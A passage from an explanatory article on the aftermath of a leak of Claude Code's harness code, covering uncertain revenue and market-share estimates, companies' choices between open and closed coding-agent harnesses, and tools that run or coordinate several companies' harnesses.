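These figures cover the whole company, and nobody knows how fast Claude Code would have grown without the leak. PitchBook (2026) estimates Claude Code's own annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of the enterprise coding market at 54%. But press coverage of the leak already included the $2.5 billion figure, so it can't show what happened afterwards. The market share figure may be just as old.

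### Open and closed harnesses

Companies have gone both ways on publishing their harness code since the leak, so there is no clear sign that it convinced them the code wasn't worth hiding. OpenAI and Mistral were still developing in public in July, and the payments company Block gave its harness, Goose, to a foundation in April. But in May, Google announced that the closed Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI, whose consumer service it ended on June 18. xAI's Grok Build, also from May, is closed too, although it supports shared conventions such as skills, hooks and MCP.

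Google's move suggests that it sees some value in keeping a harness private. It had already seen a competitor, Alibaba, build Qwen Code from a copy of Gemini CLI's open code. Google may also have wanted simpler branding or tighter control over who uses its service.

Competitors can now also use Claude Code without copying it. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably. Omnigent, which the data company Databricks released in June, coordinates harnesses from many companies. In its main example, an agent running on Claude Code assigns all the coding to six companies' harnesses, and its instructions require a different company's harness to review each result.
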